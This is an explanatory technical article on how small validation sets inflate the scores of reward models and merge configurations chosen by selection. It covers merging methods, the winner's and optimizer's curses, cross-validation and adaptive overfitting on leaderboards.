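# How small validation sets mislead when selecting reward models and merge configurations

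## How reward models and merges are built and chosen

A reward model gives a response a score meant to reflect how good people would find it. Developers of language models use these scores where asking a person each time would be too expensive or too slow. Most reward models start out as ordinary language models. A team usually trains several, or merges existing models into new ones, then tests them all on a set of labelled examples and keeps the one that performs best. When a team compares dozens of candidates on a few hundred examples, part of the winner's measured performance is luck.

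### Training and scoring a reward model

The raw material is the preference pair: one prompt with two responses and a label that marks the better response. To turn a language model into a reward model, developers remove the layer that predicts the next word and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. Write $r(x, y)$ for the number the model gives to response $y$ to prompt $x$. The usual training method rests on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In it, the probability that one response beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. Training looks for the weights that make the observed labels most probable, which amounts to minimising this loss, as Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, write it:

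$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $y^+$ is the response with the better label and $y^-$ is the other one. The loss is 0.69 when their scores are equal, 0.13 when $y^+$ scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score of 3 has no meaning on its own.

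*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes several uses of reward scores in making a language model. In reinforcement learning, the model in training (the policy) writes responses, and the reward model's scores steer its updates. In best-of-N sampling, the system writes N responses and returns the one with the highest score, without updating any weights. Rejection sampling uses the same ranking to build a dataset for further training. Reward models matter most when a program cannot check the answers, and some tasks do not need them. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which a program could check every answer, so the developers did not have to train a reward model or deal with its noise.

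The standard measure of a reward model is its pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it scores the labelled-better response higher. On $n$ pairs:

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i, y_i^+) > r(x_i, y_i^-)\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Random guessing gets 50%. The measure counts a narrow lead as much as a wide one.

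### Merging models

Merging produces a new model by arithmetic on the weights of old ones. The simplest form is a weighted average. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights of two models with the same architecture, the merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_A + \lambda\,\theta_B$$

where the mixing weight $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1.

Averaging two networks trained separately from scratch usually produces a model much worse than either, because the two store their features in unrelated positions. Models fine-tuned from the same starting model mostly keep their features in the same positions, and their weights stay close together. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a bound that shows why closeness helps. The loss of an equal average of two trained models exceeds the mean of their separate losses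 by at most $\frac{L}{8}\lVert\theta_A - \theta_B\rVert^2$, where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the models' weights and $L$ measures how sharply the loss surface can curve. Halving the distance between the weights therefore cuts the bound to a quarter.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) wanted a reward model that could judge mathematics, but preference pairs in a specialist field need expert labellers. Language models fine-tuned on mathematics were already free to download, so the team used one to build *DogeRM*, an early merged reward model. They averaged the internal layers of a general reward model built on LLaMA-2 7B with those of MAmmoTH-7B, a mathematics model from the same base, and kept the reward model's scoring layer. With a weight of $\lambda = 0.35$ on the mathematics model, accuracy on the mathematics part of RewardBench, a public set of preference pairs, rose from 68.2% to 85.2%,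 while accuracy on the benchmark's hard chat questions fell from 47.6% to 44.7%. They tested $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, for 21 settings including the two unmerged endpoints, and recommended values between 0.2 and 0.5.

Other methods work on what fine-tuning changed. Task arithmetic subtracts the starting weights $\theta_0$ from each fine-tuned model to get a task vector, $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$, and adds scaled task vectors back:

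$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i$$

The $\lambda_i$ need not sum to 1, so a merge can exaggerate a skill as well as dilute it.

Task vectors can also conflict, when one model raises a weight that another lowers. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam et al., 2023) deals with this in three steps. It keeps the largest $k$% of changes in each task vector and sets the rest to zero. For each weight, it then elects the sign, positive or negative, with the larger total change. Finally, it averages only the changes that agree with the elected sign, multiplies the result by $\lambda$ and adds it to $\theta_0$. For example, if three models changed one weight by +0.5, +0.3 and −0.4, the total is positive, so the −0.4 is dropped and the merged change is +0.4 before scaling by $\lambda$. A plain average would be about +0.13.

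DARE, short for "drop and rescale", thins the task vectors at random. It deletes each change with probability $p$ and divides the survivors by $1-p$, so that the expected change stays the same:

$$\hat{\tau}_i = \frac{1}{1-p}\, m_i \odot \tau_i$$

Here $m_i$ is a random vector of zeros and ones, in which each entry is 1 with probability $1-p$, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The density is the share of changes that survive, which is $k$% in TIES and $1-p$ in DARE. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), which compares ways to combine five specialist models, used DARE with $p = 0.8$, so the density was 0.2 and each surviving change was multiplied by five. Another rule, often TIES, then combines the thinned vectors that DARE produces. A merge configuration is one choice of method, mixing weight and density.

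When there is no validation data, Yadav and colleagues recommend fixed settings, keeping the top 20% and setting $\lambda = 1$. On the language model T5-base, these settings averaged 69.7 across tasks, while settings tuned on validation data averaged 73.9. On the larger of two vision models, the result was 86.0 with or without tuning. Teams search for better settings because of gains like the one on T5-base, but they don't know beforehand whether tuning will help.

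Merged reward models have since been used in production. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists weight-averaged reward models, trained on human feedback, among the reward sources for its reinforcement learning. The developer infly averaged two 70-billion-parameter reward models that scored 94.3 and 94.4 on RewardBench. The merged model scored 95.1 and ranked first on the leaderboard in December 2024. *UMM-RM* (2025) merges parts of a single model. The model's layers contain several parallel sub-networks during training, which are then combined into one by weighted average. This is meant to make the reward model's flaws harder for a policy to exploit.

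Merging does not always help. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a sweep of $\lambda$ between a reward model for generated images and the model it was fine-tuned from, and no mixture beat the fine-tuned reward model. One mixture in such a sweep will still score higher than the others, and someone who looked only at the scores could mistake it for a real improvement.

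### Where the candidates come from

A candidate is any reward model variant, checkpoint or merge configuration that a team could choose. Merging creates new candidates without further training. Lin and colleagues spent eight hours training their LLaMA-2 reward model, but each further value of $\lambda$ required only some arithmetic and a round of scoring. The number of candidates can therefore grow quickly, and a grid of 21 mixing weights, five densities and two methods gives 210 configurations.

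Automated search can cover many more configurations. In *Surrogate Benchmarks for Model Merging Optimization*, Akizuki, Kudo and colleagues (2025) gave each of the 32 layers in two source models its own mixing weight, 64 settings in all, and collected 133,404 scored merges. Some came from random sampling and others from an evolutionary algorithm, which scores a batch of configurations and draws the next batch from the neighbourhood of the best. They estimate that scoring one DARE-TIES merge takes about five minutes on a single A100 processor. A faster published method takes three and a half minutes per merge, or a little over 58 hours for 1,000 merges. Scoring a reward model on a few hundred pairs should take less time still, because it only reads each response and returns a number, while their merged models had to write out solutions to mathematics problems.

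The same habit is common when merging policies. *To Mix or To Merge* compares four merging rules, each with and without DARE. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of language model agents that learn in several stages, compares uniform weights with weights from a grid search. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes a company's self-hosted language model, merges three specialist models in two stages and picks every coefficient by grid search over the merged checkpoints.

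Ordinary training also produces variants, but it takes more compute. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models by varying the number of passes over the data (one to three), the learning rate, the starting model and the mix of preference data. For each pairing of starting model and data, they list the best result across hyperparameters and random seeds, so each entry has already been selected from several runs. Changing only the seed is enough to produce candidates, as when *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of decisions under written rules, fits every reward model configuration three times. Ramé and colleagues vary the order of the data, the learning rate, the dropout rate (the share of units that training switches off at random) and the reward model's starting checkpoint.

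They use the results differently, though. They average all the variants with equal weights instead of picking a winner, so the averaging itself uses no validation scores. A greedy soup, which Song and Zheng also describe, adds models to an average one at a time and keeps each only if the validation loss improves, so it reuses the same validation data for every model it tries.

### Why validation sets are small and machine-labelled

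The validation set consists of the labelled pairs used to choose among candidates. A careful team also holds back a test set, which it uses only once, to measure the candidate it has chosen.

Good pairs are expensive to produce, even for a well-staffed public benchmark. Malik and colleagues started with around 3,000 high-quality prompts for their benchmark and kept 1,865 after further checking. These included 183 mathematics items, all verified by hand, and 160 items for precise instruction following. A team that wants a reward model for tax advice or a new programming language may have no existing pairs, and the people qualified to label them charge high rates.

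Teams therefore also use machine labels, which are preference labels produced by a model, called the labeller, instead of a person. The practice is routine in training data. Lin and colleagues trained their reward model on preferences labelled by GPT-4, and one of Malik and colleagues' data mixes contains 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o. Because machine labels are cheap, they can also allow large validation sets. Ramé and colleagues, for example, tested on 92,000 machine-labelled pairs of summaries. But summaries of forum posts are easy to obtain. In a new domain, teams run out of realistic prompts before they run out of labels, and every candidate has to score each pair they add.

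A candidate's fresh-data accuracy is the accuracy it would have on unlimited new pairs labelled in the same way as the validation set. Its human-label accuracy is the accuracy it would have if careful people labelled the new pairs. Adding machine-labelled pairs to the validation set helps a team estimate fresh-data accuracy more precisely, but it does not reduce any difference between the two accuracies caused by the labeller's errors.

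### Sampling error, and two ways to lose

A validation score misses the fresh-data accuracy because the validation set is one draw from many possible ones. The standard error gives the typical size of the miss. For a candidate with fresh-data accuracy $p$ and $n$ independently drawn pairs, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a candidate with a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error on 400 pairs is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 / 400} \approx 0.022$, or 2.2 percentage points. About 95% of validation sets of this size would give the candidate a score between 70.8% and 79.2%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many pairs. The increase from 94.4 to 95.1 that put infly's merge on top of the leaderboard would be about three pairs out of 400.

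That much applies to a single candidate scored once. Choosing among several adds two harms, which are easy to run together. Take three candidates, A, B and C, and three validation sets of 400 pairs that a team might have drawn (the figures are invented, but errors of this size are ordinary):

| Candidate | Fresh-data accuracy | Score on set 1 | Score on set 2 | Score on set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
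| A | 76.0 | 75.0 | **78.5** | 74.5 |
| B | 75.0 | **78.0** | 76.0 | **75.0** |
| C | 74.0 | 73.5 | 75.5 | 72.0 |
| Winner's score minus its fresh-data accuracy | | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Best fresh-data accuracy minus the winner's | | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

With set 1, the team picks B and believes it scores 78%. B's true score is 75%, one point below A's. With set 2, the team picks the right candidate but overestimates its score. Set 3 leads the team to pick the wrong candidate, although its estimate of that candidate's score is accurate.

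Selection bias, or the winner's curse, is the average amount by which the winner's validation score exceeds its fresh-data accuracy. It matters when somebody relies on the score, for instance to decide whether a new reward model beats the one already in use. Selection regret is the fresh-data accuracy lost when the winner is not the best candidate, and it occurs whether or not anyone later relies on the score. When all candidates are equally good, regret is always zero, but the winner's validation score still tends to be too high.

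They also have different remedies. A final test set gives an estimate of the winner's accuracy that is free of selection bias, but it doesn't reduce the regret, because the team has already chosen. Reducing the regret requires a better comparison before the choice, which usually means more pairs.

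## Why the best of many noisy scores is too high

Suppose a team builds every merge configuration it wants to try before scoring any of them, so no candidate depends on any score. The winner's score will still be too high, although the problem is milder than in a search where earlier scores shape later candidates.

Suppose a team tests two candidates, both with 75% accuracy on fresh data, and reports the higher validation score. Each score is equally likely to be 2 points too high or 2 points too low, and the errors are independent. In three cases out of four, at least one score is 77%, so the team reports 77%. It reports 73% only when both scores are too low. The reported score therefore averages 76%, although each candidate's score averages 75%.

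### Equally good candidates

With a few hundred pairs, validation scores follow a normal curve closely. Let $k$ candidates have the same fresh-data accuracy $p$, and write candidate $j$'s score as $p + \text{SE}\cdot Z_j$, where SE is the standard error and $Z_j$ is a draw from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The highest score belongs to the candidate with the highest draw, so

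$$\text{selection bias} = \text{SE} \times m_k, \qquad m_k = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_k)\big]$$

If the draws are independent, all $k$ of them fall below a value $z$ with probability $\Phi(z)^k$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability for a single draw. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and its mean is

$$m_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, k\, \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{k-1}\, dz$$

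with $\varphi$ the normal density. Numerical integration gives 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.31 for 58 and 3.24 for 1,000.

$m_k$ also has a simple upper bound, $m_k \le \sqrt{2 \ln k}$. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves a general version. For any positive $\theta$, the quantity $e^{\theta \max Z_j}$ is at most the sum of all the $e^{\theta Z_j}$, each of which averages $e^{\theta^2/2}$. Taking logarithms gives $\theta\, m_k \le \ln k + \theta^2/2$, and setting $\theta = \sqrt{2 \ln k}$ gives the tightest bound. The bound is 2.15 for 10 candidates, 2.85 for 58 and 3.72 for 1,000, which is too loose to use as an estimate, but it holds even when the $Z_j$ are not independent.

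At 75% accuracy, the bias in percentage points is:

| Candidates | $m_k$ | 100 pairs | 400 pairs | 2,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 58 | 2.31 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 210 | 2.76 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 14.0 | 7.0 | 3.1 |

The normal curve overstates the extremes a little, because a score of 75% has less room above it than below. For 1,000 candidates on 100 pairs, the true figure is closer to 13 points than 14.

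The upward bias in the best score grows fastest over the first few candidates and slowly after that. Going from 10 to 1,000 candidates roughly doubles it, and quadrupling the number of pairs halves it. A team that tries ten equally good candidates on 400 pairs should expect to report about 78% for a model that is right 75% of the time.

An ordinary confidence interval around the winner's score gives little protection. With 58 equally good, independent candidates, a 90% interval contains the winner's true accuracy only if the largest of 58 standard normal draws is below 1.645, which happens about 5% of the time. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated the same situation in *Inference conditional on selection*. When the candidates were equally good, the usual 90% interval for the winner contained the true value in 0.85% of 2,000 datasets.

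### Candidates that make the same mistakes

The worst assumption in that table is that the candidates' scores are independent. Every candidate is evaluated on the same pairs, and merges of the same two parents tend to fail on the same ones. If a validation set contains too many hard pairs, all the scores drop together and no candidate gains an advantage.

Suppose every two candidates' scores have the same correlation $\rho$. Each draw then splits into a part that all candidates share and a part of its own:

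$$Z_j = \sqrt{\rho}\, C + \sqrt{1-\rho}\, U_j$$

where $C$ and the $U_j$ are independent standard normals. The shared part $C$ moves every score equally, so it cannot affect who wins, and it averages zero over validation sets. Only the individual parts compete. The bias becomes

$$\text{selection bias} = \text{SE} \times \sqrt{1-\rho} \times m_k$$

For 58 candidates, 400 pairs and $\rho = 0.8$, the upward bias in the best score falls from about 5 points to 2.2. The shared error still shifts the scores on any one validation set, typically by 1.9 points, but it is as likely to raise them as to lower them.

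Few teams know $\rho$, but they can count disagreements. The disagreement rate $d$ is the share of pairs on which exactly one of two candidates is right. For two candidates of equal accuracy $p$,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{d}{2p(1-p)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{selection bias} = m_k \sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

Accuracy does not appear in the second formula. At 75% accuracy, two independent candidates would disagree on 37.5% of pairs. With a correlation of 0.8, they would disagree on 7.5%, or 30 pairs out of 400. Only those 30 pairs determine which candidate scores higher.

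*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured how similar real image classifiers are, to help explain why researchers had reused the same public test sets for years with surprisingly little overfitting. It compared 66 well-known models for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, by how often each pair was both right or both wrong. The mean agreement was 85%, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8% of the images and wrong on the same 4.7%.

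Mania and colleagues then calculated how many models one could test on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images while keeping every score within 1 point of its true value, with 95% probability. The standard calculation, which adds up each model's chance of missing by more than that, gives 257,397 models. Accounting for how similar each pair of models is gives about four times as many. Assuming that some images are easy for every model and that mistakes on the rest are independent gives around 100 million. Real models do not quite meet this stronger assumption, because they also share mistakes on the harder images, but Mania and colleagues argue that this probably makes the true number even larger.

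High agreement doesn't always mean high correlation, because accurate models agree on most items by being right. In an automated search for network designs on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, 20 randomly chosen designs averaged 96.8% accuracy and agreed on 97.5% of images. That is much higher agreement than among the ImageNet models, but the formula for $\rho$ gives a correlation of about 0.6 for both sets if the models in each set are treated as equally accurate. A correlation of 0.6 would cut the bias by a little over a third. Merges that differ by a small step in mixing weight are probably more correlated than this, but a team should measure the correlation instead of assuming it.

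### An effective number of candidates

If 58 candidates mostly repeat each other, counting them as 58 seems wrong. Mania and colleagues formalise this with a similarity cover, a set of reference models chosen so that every candidate closely matches one reference at least as accurate as itself and another no more accurate. In part of their error bound, they replace $k$ with $N_\eta$, the size of the smallest such cover, where $\eta$ is the required rate of agreement.

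The idea is sound, but the bound is too loose to help with a few hundred pairs. The relevant term is $\sqrt{2\ln(4N_\eta/\delta)/n}$, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. With 400 pairs and $\delta = 0.05$, this term is 15 points even if a single reference covers every candidate ($N_\eta = 1$). The standard bound for 58 unrelated candidates is tighter, at about 10 points.

A small simulation works better. The team makes a table of which pairs each candidate got right, with a row per candidate and a column per pair, and calculates the covariances between the rows. It then draws several thousand sets of normal noise, one value per candidate, using those covariances divided by $n$, and averages the largest value in each set. As de la Pena and colleagues show, this average is the bias for equally good candidates with normally distributed errors, however the candidates are correlated.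 To get the effective number of candidates, the team divides the average by SE and finds the $k$ whose $m_k$ matches the result. Bootstrap corrections, which resample the pairs, use the same table.

For 58 candidates with $\rho = 0.8$, the simulated value would be about 1.03, which is $m_4$, so luck raises the best score as much as it would with four independent candidates. A thousand candidates with the same correlation would count as eight or nine. Near-duplicates add little bias, which is a good argument for scoring a fine grid in full if scoring takes little compute, but they also add little chance of finding a better candidate.

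### Real gaps, and the optimizer's curse

So far every candidate has been equally good, which is the worst case for bias because the candidate with the luckiest score always wins. When candidates differ in quality, the luckiest one may be too poor to win, and the winner's score is then inflated by less. Real differences in quality therefore reduce the bias or leave it unchanged.

They do not remove it. James Smith and Robert Winkler made the general point in decision analysis in 2006, under the name of the optimizer's curse: someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a two-line proof, which is easiest to follow as an identity. Let $w$ be the winner and $b$ the truly best candidate, with scores $s$ and fresh-data accuracies $p$.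 Then

$$s_w - p_w = (p_b - p_w) + (s_w - s_b) + (s_b - p_b)$$

The first bracket is the selection regret, which cannot be negative because $b$ is the best. The second cannot be negative because $w$ has the highest score. The third averages zero because the choice of $b$ does not depend on its score. So, on average, the winner's score is either too high or correct. The proof does not assume normality, independence or equal standard errors.

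The identity also implies that the bias is never smaller than the average regret, so a team can put an upper limit on the accuracy it is losing without knowing which candidate is best. The identity also explains a confusion in the literature. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that some work on the winner's curse compares the winning estimate with the true value of the best option, and some with the true value of the selected option. These true values differ by exactly the regret.

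Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values to show how the gaps affect disappointment, the amount by which the chosen option's score exceeds its true value. Their original disappointment figures were wrong, so the ones here come from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. With no gaps, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard errors, and the chance of picking the best option is 33%. With gaps of one standard error, the figures are 0.54 (originally published as 0.22) and 73%. With gaps of two, they are 0.21 and 92%. On 400 pairs at 75% accuracy, two standard errors is 4.3 points, and neighbouring settings in a merge grid will rarely differ by that much.

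For larger numbers of candidates, Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a formula that separates luck from merit. Suppose the candidates' true accuracies are themselves spread along a normal curve with standard deviation $s$, and let $e = \sqrt{d/2n}$ be the individual part of the noise. The winner's lead over the average candidate is then $m_k\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$ on average, and the share of it due to luck is $e^2/(s^2+e^2)$. This gives

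$$\text{bias} = \frac{m_k\, e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}, \qquad \text{regret} = m_k\, s\left(1 - \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\right)$$

where the second formula follows from the same assumptions. For 58 candidates, 400 pairs and a disagreement rate of 7.5%, the results in percentage points are:

| Spread of true accuracies ($s$) | Selection bias | Selection regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
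| 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Bias falls steadily as the candidates spread out. Regret rises and then falls, peaking at about 0.7 points when the spread is a little smaller than the noise. When candidates are nearly tied, picking the wrong one loses little accuracy, and when they are far apart, the best one usually scores highest. A small validation set is therefore less of a problem for a team that only wants a good merge than for one that has to report how good the merge is.

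*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), a study of how tuning can overfit the validation data, found that the resulting loss in performance was usually mild. In about 10% of cases, though, the chosen setting did worse on new data than the default or the first one tried.

A team can estimate $s$ by subtracting $e^2$ from the variance of its own scores and taking the square root. If the 58 scores have a standard deviation of 1.4 points and $e$ is 0.97, then $s$ is about 1, and nearly half of the winner's lead is luck. If the grid contains a few broken merges, they widen the spread without making the leading candidates easier to tell apart, so the formula underestimates the role of luck. Hu and Tang saw this in their data, where a few disastrous candidates made the normal version of the formula too optimistic.

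Their experiments otherwise support the formula. They had language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and also scored every version on 600 held-out questions. They then repeatedly split those questions in two, picked winners on one part and checked them on the other. Across nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 questions, the formula predicted the share of the winner's lead that remained on the other part with an average error of 0.06, or 0.03 when they replaced the normal curve with the actual spread of the candidates. With 16 selection questions, between 1% and 51% of the lead remained.

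They also checked the first round of actual searches, in which no earlier choice had used the selection set. They adjusted the prediction because the system accepted a rewrite only if it beat the current instruction. With 16 questions, the accepted rewrites' gains were too high by 9.1 points on average, compared with a predicted 9.0. With 64 questions, they were too high by 3.2 points, compared with a predicted 3.8. The predictions for individual settings were off by several points, so the formula is better for estimating the likely size of the problem than for correcting a particular score.

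### Why cross-validation does not help

The best of many cross-validation scores also tends to be too high. Cross-validation splits the data into, say, ten parts, trains a model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test. The average score is nearly unbiased for one fixed setting, but it is still noisy, so when a team reports the highest average across many settings, that score is probably high partly by chance.

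Cross-validation doesn't change the scores of merges or finished reward models. Nothing is retrained for each part, so the average accuracy over ten equal parts is the same as the accuracy on the whole validation set.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured the effect where training does take place. They used kernel ridge regression, a classifier with only two settings to tune, on 13 standard datasets, most of them in 100 different random splits. In one version, they tuned the settings once on all the data available for model building and then ran ten-fold cross-validation with those settings fixed. In the other, they tuned afresh inside each fold, so that the test part played no role in the choice. Here are the error rates for five of the datasets:

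| Dataset | Tuned once on all the data | Tuned inside each fold | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 26.28% | 27.47% | 1.19 |
| Thyroid | 3.74% | 4.28% | 0.54 |
| Heart | 16.34% | 16.57% | 0.24 |
| Banana | 10.36% | 10.50% | 0.14 |
| Twonorm | 2.48% | 2.50% | 0.02 |

The first version looked better on all 13 datasets, and on 11 of them the difference was more than twice its standard error. Most of the biases are small in absolute terms. But on the breast cancer data, the three competing classifiers that Cawley and Talbot tested without this bias differed by only about 0.2 points, so a bias of 1.19 could easily have reversed their order.

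Having more settings to tune made things worse. Cawley and Talbot also tried a richer version of the classifier, with a separate setting for each input feature. The simple version is a special case of the richer one, so the richer one's best possible result is at least as good. On the heart disease data, the tuned richer version had a better cross-validation error measure than the simple one (37.0 versus 42.6) but a higher error rate on new data (22.8% versus 16.7%). The richer version was significantly better on only one of the 13 datasets. The tuning moved step by step towards better scores, so choosing from a fixed list of candidates might have done less harm.

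Tuning inside each fold, known as nested cross-validation, removes most of the bias. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tested it on random data with no difference between the two classes, so no classifier could beat guessing. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* reports that the ordinary cross-validation error of the tuned classifiers was much too optimistic, while the nested estimate was almost unbiased. A team with finished candidates can do something similar by picking a winner on nine tenths of the pairs, scoring it on the remaining tenth, and repeating this until each tenth has been held out once. The winner may differ between rounds, so the result describes the selection procedure rather than any one model.

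The extra work of nested cross-validation may not improve the choice. *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (Wainer and Cawley, 2018) compared ordinary and nested cross-validation for choosing among 12 learning algorithms on 115 datasets. The two methods picked the same algorithm 62% of the time. When they disagreed, the difference in accuracy on new data was usually too small to matter in practice. The formulas predict this for near-ties, where the winning score is biased but the choice causes little regret.

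Wainer and Cawley are right to limit the conclusion to algorithms with few settings. A method with more settings gets more chances at a lucky score, and this unequal bias can change which method wins. In their data, gradient boosting, which had one more setting than its two closest rivals, ranked first by ordinary cross-validation but third by nested cross-validation. Comparing merging methods by their best scores can cause the same problem. If two methods are equally good, and a team tries 5 configurations of one and 200 of the other on 400 pairs at 75% accuracy, the second will lead by about 3.4 points on average if errors are independent, and by about 1.5 points if their correlation is 0.8.

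## When each new candidate depends on earlier scores

Most teams score candidates in batches and use the results to design the next batch. For example, if merges with a larger share of the mathematics model score higher, the team builds the next batch around that setting. Scoring the new candidates on the same validation set is called adaptive reuse, and it can inflate scores much faster than choosing the best candidate from a fixed list.

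### Why the earlier formula stops working

The formula for a fixed list treats each candidate's error on the validation set as a random draw that averages zero. That is reasonable if the team chose the candidate without knowing these pairs. But now the team merges candidates 3 and 7 because both scored well. They scored well partly because the validation set happens to contain pairs that suit them, and a mixture of the two will probably suit the same pairs, so its error no longer averages zero. The new candidate depends on the validation set, since a different 400 pairs would have led the team to build something else.

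Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on leaderboards for machine learning competitions, start from the standard guarantee for $k$ candidates fixed in advance. The probability that any score misses its true value by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

With 58 candidates, 400 pairs and a 5% chance of failure, this gives the earlier bound of about 10 points. Solving for $\varepsilon$ leaves $k$ inside a logarithm, so the error is of order $\sqrt{\log k / n}$.

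A counting argument in Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021) extends the guarantee for fixed candidates to adaptive searches. A score on $n$ pairs can take only $n+1$ values, so the first score can lead to at most $n+1$ different second candidates. Each of those can lead to at most $n+1$ third candidates, and so on. The team follows only one path through this tree, but the whole tree is fixed before anyone draws the data, so the guarantee applies to every candidate in it. The tree has at most $(n+1)^k$ candidates, and the logarithm of that number is $k\log(n+1)$, so the error is at most of order $\sqrt{k\log(n+1)/n}$.

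A single follow-up candidate raises the error bound only a little. The tree then has 402 candidates instead of two, and the bound on 400 pairs rises from 7.4 points to 11. After 58 rounds it is 66 points, which is too wide to be useful.

Blum and Hardt also describe a procedure whose error grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$, so apart from the factor $\log(n+1)$, the upper bound cannot be improved for the worst case. To keep the error constant, a team needs a validation set that grows with $\log k$ if the candidates are fixed, but in proportion to $k$ in the adaptive worst case.

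### Scoring 62% with coin flips

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) calls this procedure the majority attack. It is easiest to follow when the labels are random. Suppose we have 400 validation pairs labeled by coin flip, so every possible reward model has a true accuracy of 50%. We generate 58 predictors that also choose the better response by coin flip, and score them. If a predictor scores below 50%, we reverse all its choices, so that 47% becomes 53%. We then build a final candidate that decides each pair by a majority vote of the 58.

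Before any reversal, a predictor's score is $\frac12 + \frac{Z}{2\sqrt n}$, where $Z$ is approximately a standard normal draw. Reversing the poor ones replaces $Z$ with $|Z|$, which averages $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8$. The average voter is therefore right on a validation pair with probability

$$\frac12 + \frac{0.4}{\sqrt n}$$

or 52% for 400 pairs. That is a tiny advantage, but the vote adds up 58 of them. On any one pair, the expected number of correct votes is about 30.2, compared with the 29 that would make a tie, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{58}/2 \approx 3.8$. The correct side is ahead by 0.3 standard deviations. For general $k$ and $n$ the lead is $0.8\sqrt{k/n}$ standard deviations, so

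$$\text{expected validation accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(0.8\sqrt{k/n}\right)$$

With 58 predictors and 400 validation pairs, the vote scores 62%, while the best single predictor scores about 56%. On fresh pairs, the vote is right 50% of the time because each predictor in it guesses at random.

| Random predictors | Best single score | Majority vote's score | True accuracy of both |
|---|---|---|---|
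| 10 | 54% | 55% | 50% |
| 58 | 56% | 62% | 50% |
| 210 | 57% | 72% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 58% | 90% | 50% |

Combining ten predictors barely matters, but combining 1,000 makes random noise look like an excellent reward model, even though the best single score is still close to 58.

Only the last candidate in this procedure depends on any score, since the team could have generated all the random predictors beforehand. As Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, a single round of adaptivity can cause severe overfitting. A team's risk therefore depends on how much information from the scores goes into the next candidate, as well as on the number of rounds.

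Blum and Hardt's version drops the predictors that score worse than chance instead of reversing them. About half the predictors are left to vote, and with 58 predictors the vote would score about 58.5%. They simulated it with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public leaderboard. The final entry scored far better than chance on the leaderboard but close to 50% on the other 8,000 labels.

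Someone who can change individual answers can learn the labels without random predictors. Reversing one answer raises or lowers the score by exactly 1/400, which reveals that pair's label. After 401 scores, they know every label, and the next candidate can score 100%. In the worst case, exact scores therefore cannot stay reliable for many more than $n$ adaptive candidates.

### Merge searches that combine the winners

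No team would build a reward model from coin flips, but several merging methods do keep what scored well and combine it.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) introduced the greedy soup, an average of model weights built one model at a time, in *Model soups*. They fine-tuned 72 versions of CLIP, an image model, with different training settings and ranked them by validation accuracy. They then tried adding each model to the soup in that order, keeping it if the soup's validation score did not fall. This takes 72 validation evaluations for the ranking and up to 71 more for the averages. Because the soup starts with the best single model, its validation score can never be lower than that model's, so a higher validation score is no evidence that the soup is better.

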